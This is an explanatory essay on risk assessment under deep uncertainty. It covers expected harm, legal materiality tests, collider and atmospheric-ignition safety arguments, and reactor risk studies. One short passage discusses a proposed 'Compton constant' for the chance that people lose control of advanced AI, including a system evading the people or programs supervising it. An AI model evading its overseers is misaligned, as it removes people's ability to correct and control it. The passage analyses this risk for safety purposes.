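# Weighing the benefits of AI against risks of unknown size

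## Probability, severity and what makes a risk material

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do, to decide whether to act. Regulators use it to set limits on chemicals and license reactors, insurers use it to set premiums, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence. It works best for events that have happened many times, such as road deaths. It is harder with new technologies, where the worst outcome may never have happened, nobody can measure its probability, and the benefits of going ahead may be large.

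The probability of a risk is the chance that the event happens within a stated period, and its severity is how much harm follows if it does, in deaths, money or another stated unit. Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all the outcomes. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 50,000 deaths has an expected harm of 50 deaths, the same as an event certain to kill 50 people. Many people would treat the two cases differently, perhaps with good reason. Expected harm is still the usual starting point because it puts rare disasters and routine losses on one scale.

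*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and defined each level for several kinds of harm, such as physical injury and economic loss. Such a scale lets a panel compare unlike harms. But calculating expected harm requires a unit whose values can be added. Multiplying these ratings by a probability doesn't give a usable result, because a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2.

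To compare deaths with the cost of preventing them, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. It is not the price of any particular person's life, and it is far from exact. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million and directed analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million.

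People disagree about how far to trust such figures. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, reported that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency finalized an air pollution rule without putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, a major break from precedent. The agency said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that leaving out the dollar value did not mean ignoring the effect on health. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), a commentary on the decision, granted that past practice had exaggerated the benefits of cutting fine particles but objected to leaving them out altogether. The objection seems right, because an effect without a number tends to be counted as zero when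 the totals are added up, and zero is usually a worse estimate than the one left out. Calculating with both a low and a high value, as the transport department does, is a better way to avoid false precision.

### Materiality in securities law

Almost everything carries some expected harm, so decision-makers need a way to tell which risks deserve attention. US securities law has an unusually clear one. It forbids companies to mislead investors about "material" facts, so courts have had to decide which facts are material.

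The standard test of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder's family, and five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees. The board proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National's securities, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued, claiming that the statement left out material facts. An appeals court largely agreed, counting as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court found that standard too broad and held that a fact is material only if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote.

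Almost any fact might matter to some shareholder, and Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the opinion, warned that managers afraid of liability would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". Under the test, a missing fact has to carry real weight in a reasonable person's deliberations or, in Marshall's other wording, significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. Nobody has to prove that it would have changed anyone's vote. The "total mix" wording partly explains the result. The statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did tell shareholders about the 34% stake and the five directors. Given those disclosures, the justices declined to hold that the chairmanship was so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree about it.

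TSC concerned existing facts, whereas a risk may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with that harder problem in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). From September 1976, Combustion Engineering held merger talks with Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the parties agree in principle on price and structure, partly because earlier talks often collapse.

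The justices refused to draw that line. They reasoned that any rule that treats a single fact as always decisive will catch too much or too little. They took over a formula from a 1968 appeals decision, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, under which the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude for the company. They also endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's argument that a buyout is the most important event that can happen to a small company, because it ends the company's existence. Talks about such a merger can therefore become material early, even though many talks at that stage fail. The opinion gives no arithmetic for the balancing, but an encyclopedia entry on the case, NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, describes the test as probability multiplied by magnitude, which for a harmful event is expected harm.

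Friendly's remark about failed talks appeals to a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. The cases chosen as comparable are the reference class, and that choice can determine the probability estimate. Companies that have merely discussed a merger presumably complete one much less often than companies whose boards have passed resolutions and instructed investment bankers. The justices told lower courts to look for those two signs, among others, and so in effect to narrow the reference class. Mergers provide plenty of past cases to sort, but a new technology may have no close precedents, or several candidate classes whose base rates differ enormously.

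### From investors to the public

Some AI laws now also use the word "material", but a similar idea was applied to public risks long before, under the word "significant". In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that cut the permitted workplace exposure to benzene, a cause of leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. Four of the justices in the majority held that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration first had to find a "significant" risk. They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. But a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant, they wrote, if regularly breathing gasoline vapors containing 2% benzene kills one person in a thousand.

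The water example is weaker than it looks because it leaves out how many people drink. If 300 million people each drink one glass a day, that is about 110 billion glasses a year, and at one death per billion glasses, about 110 people die each year. At $14.2 million per death, the annual loss is roughly $1.6 billion. The probability alone is not enough to judge whether such a risk is material, because that also depends on what it would cost to remove.

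The justices also disagreed about what to do when nobody can estimate a risk numerically. The plurality said the agency had no duty to calculate an exact probability. Justice Lewis Powell added that the law did not always require a numerical estimate, and that expert testimony could support a finding of significant risk when no known method gave a reasonable figure. Marshall, now dissenting with three colleagues, would have upheld the rule. The government had found that the rule might save many lives or few, and that nobody could calculate the number even roughly. Marshall did not think this uncertainty justified leaving workers exposed.

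A company can disclose a fact to investors in a paragraph, so the fact only has to be worth considering to count as material. Acting on a public risk usually has more serious consequences, since closing a plant or delaying a technology is expensive and sometimes leads to deaths. Such decisions need a stricter standard, so a public risk is material when its probability and severity together are large enough that it should change what people do.

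### Averaging over an unknown probability

Much of the difficulty with new technologies is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. Whether a die is loaded is uncertain in this way, and studying the die would help a great deal, though further study would not help predict the roll of a fair die.

Take a technology that could cause 1 million deaths. On one theory of how it works the probability is 1 in 100,000. On another it is 1 in 100. The evidence does not favor either theory, so each gets a weight of one half. The probability to use is the weighted average:

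0.5 × 0.00001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005005, or about 1 in 200.

The expected harm is then 5,005 deaths. The theory with the high figure accounts for 5,000 of them, or 99.9%, and the other theory for 5.

Asked for a typical value between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, many people would look for something midway in orders of magnitude. That is the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, which is about 1 in 3,160. It implies 316 deaths, about a sixteenth of the correct figure.

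| Probability used | Expected deaths | Value at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $142 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $142 billion |
| Average, about 1 in 200 | 5,005 | about $71 billion |
| Geometric mean, about 1 in 3,160 | 316 | about $4.5 billion |

Counting cases shows why the average is right. If there were 200,000 technologies like this one, half with each probability, the safer half would produce 1 catastrophe and the more dangerous half would produce 1,000, for a total of 1,001. Someone using the geometric mean would predict about 63.

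Averaging in this way can give too much influence to whoever names the most alarming number. But the expected harm is also nearly proportional to the weight on the high figure. Cutting that weight from 50% to 10% lowers the total to about 1,009 deaths, and cutting it to 1% lowers the total to about 110. The argument ought therefore to be about how much weight the pessimistic theory deserves, and a theory with no support deserves very little. Still, 110 deaths is eleven times what the optimistic theory alone implies, so being fairly sure that a risk is tiny is not enough to make the expected harm tiny. Some theorists would decide such cases by rules that use no probabilities, but anyone who does use them has to average in this way.

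### False alarms and missed hazards

Someone deciding under this kind of uncertainty can err by acting on a false alarm or by missing a real hazard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the choice for AI policy as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

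A precaution that removes a risk entirely is worth taking when p × H > C, or p > C/H, where p is the probability of the event, H is the harm if it happens, and C is the full cost of the precaution, including any benefits it gives up. A million deaths, valued at $14.2 million each, make H about $14.2 trillion. (Economists derive that value from small risks to individuals, so applying it to a mass disaster is rough at best.) For a precaution costing $20 billion, the break-even probability is about 1 in 710. The average of 1 in 200 is well above this threshold and the geometric mean is below it, so the mistake about averaging would reverse the decision.

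Finding out which theory is true is worthwhile only for precautions of intermediate cost. A $100 million precaution is worth taking even if the optimistic theory is correct, and a $200 billion one is not worth taking even if the pessimistic theory is correct. If the precaution costs $20 billion, someone who acts without knowing spends the full amount. Someone who learns the answer first has a 50% chance of spending $20 billion and a 50% chance of skipping the precaution and accepting an expected loss of $142 million, for an average of about $10.1 billion. Research that settled the question before any disaster occurred would therefore be worth up to $9.9 billion.

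The harm from restricting something safe or allowing something dangerous varies so much between cases that no single standard of proof suits them all. Banning a food dye that turns out to be harmless does very little damage, but delaying a vaccine that turns out to be safe leads to deaths, so evidence strong enough to justify the ban may be too weak to justify the delay. It also matters whether the mistake can be undone. Some missed hazards do permanent harm, whereas officials can lift an unnecessary restriction, though groups that have come to benefit from it may resist.

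Judges have favored protection where they thought missing a hazard was the worse error. In TSC, the U.S. Supreme Court resolved doubts in favor of shareholders, partly because managers control what the proxy statement contains. In the benzene case, the plurality allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions and risk overprotection, as long as reputable science supported them. Powell opposed going further for reasons of safety as much as money. He argued that thousands of toxic substances pose risks that could fairly be called significant, so an agency that ignored costs would spend heavily on some of them and protect workers less well overall.

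### Where the probabilities come from

All of these sums need a probability, which people get from theory, past frequency or expert judgement. Theory can give a very small probability even when there are no past accidents to count, because a physicist may be able to show that known laws rule a process out. That probability is only as reliable as the theory and the calculation behind it. Past frequency is based on what has happened, but it needs a reference class of comparable events, and a short record without a disaster provides little evidence about an event expected once in 10,000 years.

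Experts' judgement is used when theory and records can't provide a probability, and it is the hardest of the three to check. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A weather forecaster can test this within a year, but testing a forecast of 1 in 100,000 the same way would require something like 100,000 comparable cases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that its figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated real-world frequencies.

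The following cases test three sources of probability estimates in turn: theory, past frequency and judgement. Physicists used theory when they asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The records of reactors and laboratories provide past frequencies. Tournaments and panels have used judgement to try to estimate the risks of AI.

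## Igniting the atmosphere and particle colliders: risks bounded by theory

In 1942, when a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work, Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the air hot enough for fusion, the energy released might heat the next layer of air until it fused too, and so on around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated whether such a reaction could happen.

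Bethe found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other, and very few would collide hard enough to fuse. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had yet measured the most important quantity, how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had to estimate it.

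In 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report. They compared the energy that very hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. Electrons in air that hot give off X-rays, which pass through the surrounding air and carry energy away instead of heating the next layer. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. As long as it stays above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

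"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" exaggerates the danger wherever its inputs are uncertain. It assumes, for example, that nuclei fuse every time they hit each other hard enough, and that each fusion releases the most energy plausible. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value, about 1.6, was at roughly 100 billion degrees, while a bomb heats the air to a few million. The bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air some 57 meters in radius to that temperature, since particles from the reaction would escape from anything smaller. The paper still mentions a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it recommends further work.

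Other physicists did that work. Wiescher and Langanke describe how physicists at Oak Ridge used an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion in the early 1950s and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975), the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, described a computer calculation in which nitrogen fused five times as readily as the size of its nuclei would suggest. A simulated 375-megaton explosion set off reactions that soon stopped, after adding less than 2.5% to its energy. Batzel also pointed to the stars, which have held hot nitrogen for billions of years without any sign of unexpectedly fast burning. That argument is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone having calculated the X-ray losses correctly.

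### Where "three in a million" came from

Popular accounts often say that the physicists put the risk at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, which says that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth were above about three in a million, and that "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". So the number was the highest risk Compton would accept, but in 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it as the calculated risk. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. Horgan's figure of one in three million doesn't match Buck's text.

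The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, looked for a calculation behind the three-in-a-million figure and found none. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe suggested through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, and Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure and regard a risk of that size as borderline. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 6,900 expected deaths. The war was killing more people than that on an average day, so the limit isn't absurd if we count only people alive at the time.

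### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

A similar worry arose in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek, responding to a question about black holes, dismissed them but raised strangelets as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged one might attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek thought this implausible, but the press reported it, and Brookhaven's director asked him and three colleagues for a safety review.

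The reviewers relied mainly on theory. The revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, argues that a disaster needs four things: strange matter must be stable, small lumps of it must last long enough, a collision must be able to make one, and it must carry negative charge. The reviewers considered each unlikely. They also found evidence that depended less on theory in cosmic rays, which are nuclei and other particles that fly through space at enormous speeds. Over 5 billion years, the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei from space and iron on its surface, at energies equal to those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

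The comparison isn't exact, because RHIC uses gold, which is much rarer in cosmic rays, and works at higher energies. Another difference is that a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move fast and may break up before settling, whereas one made in a head-on collision in a machine can be almost at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae, so the number of supernovae limits how often this can happen.

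Both groups converted the evidence into upper bounds on the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life. Kent multiplied such bounds by the world population, then about 6 billion. Doing the same for the whole range gives:

| Bound | Chance of disaster, at most | Expected deaths, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven review, first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Brookhaven review, revised, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
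| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven review, revised, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

The first version of the Brookhaven review described even the 1-in-10,000 bound as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent thought this was plainly wrong, and argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill even 120 people. De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, but that is how one calculates expected harm. Kent seems clearly right that the bounds alone were not reassuring.

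Kent later guessed at how the reviewers had gone wrong. On the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were nearly certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, which would almost certainly not have survived. If the chance at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. So the Moon's survival rules out a likely disaster at RHIC but is only weak evidence against a 1-in-10,000 chance of one.

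But these were upper bounds, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. The 120 deaths are the most that the supernova evidence allows, and anyone who also trusts the theoretical arguments should expect far fewer. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers dropped their reassuring comments about the bounds and relied on theory instead. Kent proposed a much stricter limit, well below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, by scaling up British rules on radioactive waste. He granted that the benefits of the research might justify a looser limit, but nobody had made that case.

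The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, reaches higher energies, which raised the worry that it could create microscopic black holes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) summarizes a 2008 safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano as three arguments in sequence. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would be dangerous only if they also lost their electric charge quickly, because charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have lodged in the Earth, which has survived. Third, if they lasted and lost their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

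Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but did not publish a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

It is hard to be that confident in any argument. Ord and colleagues point out that a figure like Mangano's is the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. To get the actual probability one has to allow for model error, the chance that the theory or calculation behind the estimate is itself wrong:

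P(disaster) = P(disaster given sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster given flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion. The chance that its argument contains a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and if it does, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. Then:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If better physics cut the calculated risk from 1 in a billion to 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would fall by only 0.1%.

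A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physicists may do better, but they also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its Los Alamos designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew.

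An error as large as Castle Bravo's would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6 in the atmospheric calculation, but it would have been far too small to make up the temperature shortfall, which was a factor of 10,000 or more. Margins that large protect against many mistakes in the model, though not against a mistake in the theory used to calculate them.

The weakness of the formula is that, as Ord and colleagues admitted, people have very little idea of the chance of disaster given a flaw. They still argued that the LHC's safety report should not settle the question. If one would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below about 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without an argument.

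Assigning a very low chance of disaster given a flaw seems less bold than they suggest, because most flaws in a safety argument don't make the danger real. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the odd assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray bounds for RHIC would not make strangelets any easier to produce. After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a real flaw. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody is left to observe the planets that were destroyed. When they corrected for this, they got a bound of 1 in 10¹² per year, lower than the earlier one. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is only 1 in a billion, the total in the worked example falls back to about 1 in a billion. The example shows how much model error can matter, but its answer of 1 in a million depends on a made-up number.

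Independent arguments make that number less important. If a second argument for safety also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, and the two fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The second term then drops from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. Full independence is rare, which is also a problem for engineers who combine the failure rates of reactor parts in fault trees. If the second argument fails one time in ten when the first does, the term drops only to 1 in 10 million. Kent warned that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments for RHIC's safety are not fully independent, because the cosmic-ray bounds also rest on theory. The case against atmospheric ignition is stronger, since laboratory measurements and the behavior of stars both support it.

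### A "Compton constant" for AI

In 2025 Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a highly advanced AI. Compton's own figure probably never came from a calculation. The 1946 report could bound the risk because known laws set a maximum on the energy fusion could add and a minimum on the energy radiation would remove. An AI company would need a theory of similar quality, which nobody has, to connect how it trains a system with what the system does in new situations, and to put an upper bound on how far a more capable system could evade the people or programs supervising it.

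*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that people have to use expert probabilities even when they are rough, since doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. A 1-in-1,000 chance that an argument is flawed hardly changes an estimate as large as 10%. But arguments about advanced AI are surely much less reliable than that, and a flaw could mean the risk is lower as easily as higher. If an argument has a 50% chance of being wrong, the probability one would have given without it gets half the weight in the final estimate.

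## Nuclear power: calculated accident rates and the record

A nuclear power plant can't explode like an atomic bomb, because only 3% to 5% of its fuel is uranium-235, far less than a bomb needs. But radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, so if the cooling fails, the reactor's core can melt and release radioactive material. The cooling can fail because pumps jam or operators make mistakes, and no law of physics limits how often that happens.

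The US government first estimated the chance of a severe reactor accident by polling experts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 report which found that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The experts put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, conceded that nobody knew the exact probability or ever would.

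The operating record was too short to establish the true accident rate. By 1975, commercial and military power reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public. If the true rate were one such accident per 670 reactor-years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Confirming a rate of one per million reactor-years with the same confidence would take 3 million reactor-years without one.

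Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of an accident too rare to have a record by splitting it into more common failures, such as a stuck valve, that do have records. Its first full-scale use was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, its report number. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, which took about 60 people three years.

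### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

Rasmussen's team illustrated the fault tree with a loss of electric power to the safety systems. The systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls, so losing either counts as a loss of power. If each fails with probability 0.001, the chance of losing power is close to the sum, 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so its probability of failure is the product of theirs. If the grid fails 1 time in 50 and the generators fail 1 time in 20, that would be 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

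Now suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 500 when it has power. (These are round numbers, not measurements.) The event tree has three paths:

| After the pipe breaks | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power works, cooling works | 0.996 | Core survives |
| Power works, cooling fails | 0.002 | Core melts |
| Power fails, so cooling can't run | 0.002 | Core melts |

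The probabilities of the two bad paths add up to 0.004. Multiplying by the 1-in-1,000 chance of a broken pipe gives one core melt in 250,000 reactor-years. A full assessment does this for thousands of paths and adds up the results.

Multiplying the grid and generator figures assumes that the two fail independently, but one flood could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the generators fail 1 time in 4 when the grid is down, instead of 1 time in 20, the chance of losing alternating current rises to 0.005 and the rate of core melts doubles, to 1 in 125,000. The team worked hard to find such links but had little data on rare combinations of failures.

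### One in 20,000

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. The main estimate was 50 times the often-quoted 1 in a million, because small leaks and badly handled shutdowns turned out to matter more than large pipe breaks. But the team expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year.

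The executive summary compared these results with everyday risks. An American had a 1-in-4,000 chance per year of dying in a car accident and a 1-in-2-million chance of being killed by lightning. With 100 plants running, the chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, counting only deaths soon after the accident. For an accident with a 1-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the NRC study also predicted 170 cancer deaths a year, mostly over a few decades, so several thousand in all. Including cancer deaths would still have left the risk from reactors well below the risk from lightning, provided the accident probabilities were right.

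After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to check the calculations. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but found the error bounds "greatly understated". They blamed sparse data, faulty statistics and poor treatment of failures with a common cause. They also pointed out that nobody can prove that a tree includes every path to an accident.

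The reviewers couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. Failures with a common cause might make it too low, but it might be too high because the trees didn't account for operators' ability to improvise. In 1975, a worker with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling, but the operators found other ways to keep water over the core. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the upper limit implied by operating experience.

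In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, although it supported wider use of the method. An industry report, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but argued that the estimates were most likely 12 times too high.

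### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the system was overfilling and cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was left without water, and part of it melted.

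The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. But the commission did not think "operator error" explained much, because more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and the operators' training and written procedures were poor. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. That reactor was at 9% power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the core might have been damaged at full power, but nobody told the other plants what to do.

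WASH-1400 did better than its critics might have expected. It had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of core melts, while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. The President's Commission concluded from WASH-1400's figures that such an accident "should have been expected" in the 400 or so reactor-years that US plants had run. The Commission presumably meant the leak, since at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year the chance of a core *melt* in 400 reactor-years is only 2%.

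The trees' main omission was operators making an accident worse. Analysts had allowed for operators who skipped a step or left a valve in the wrong position, but had paid little attention to operators who misread the situation and turned down a working safety system. Still, the accident revived the method. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the agency's historian, Tom Wellock, writes that probabilistic risk assessment was dead "for two months", and that afterwards engineers used it to make reactors safer rather than to prove them safe.

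### Counting core melts

Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about a quarter of them in the United States. The observed rate of core melts depends on what one counts:

| Events counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, up to Three Mile Island | 1 | 400 | 1 in 400 |
| US water-cooled reactors, to date | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| World, accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
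| World, melted cores: as above, but three at Fukushima | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| World, adding partial melts at Fermi 1 in the US and twice at Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The count of three accidents seems best for judging WASH-1400, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. The number of melted cores matters more for estimating how much radioactive material escapes. Someone who cares only about modern water-cooled designs would leave out Chernobyl, whose Soviet design differed greatly from the reactors that Rasmussen's team studied.

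All but one of the counts that run to the present are between the main estimate of 1 in 20,000 and the upper bound of 1 in 3,300. The main estimate was therefore probably too low, by a factor of perhaps three to five, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would still have an 8% chance of happening. The US record alone, with one event, is consistent with rates from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. That record still makes the industry's claim that the estimates were 12 times too high look doubtful, at least for core melts.

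Fukushima also supported Lewis's doubts about common causes. WASH-1400 had concluded that earthquakes, floods and tidal waves were unlikely to affect the overall risk. At Fukushima an earthquake cut the grid connection, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

### Weighting the experts

For some parts of the calculation, such as how molten fuel would damage a containment building, there were no failure records and few experiments. The NRC had to ask experts again, this time with a formal procedure, in a study of five plants called NUREG-1150. Critics said a 1987 draft had gathered opinions too loosely, so the NRC's contractors started over. They taught panels of specialists about probability and gave them time to do their own analysis. The panels then met to argue about the evidence, and interviewers questioned each expert separately to get a full range of possible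 values instead of a single guess. The contractors averaged the answers with equal weights. The NRC also sent the 1989 draft out for peer review, which WASH-1400 had handled badly.

NUREG-1150 estimated one core-damage accident in about 250,000 reactor-years at Grand Gulf in Mississippi, but one in about 3,000 at Zion in Illinois, counting only accidents that begin with failures inside the plant. Changes at Zion then cut its estimated rate several-fold. An average for all American reactors would have hidden Zion's high rate.

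Weighting experts equally gives an overconfident expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed an alternative, the classical model, which tests the experts first. Each expert answers ten or more questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. For every quantity, they give three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

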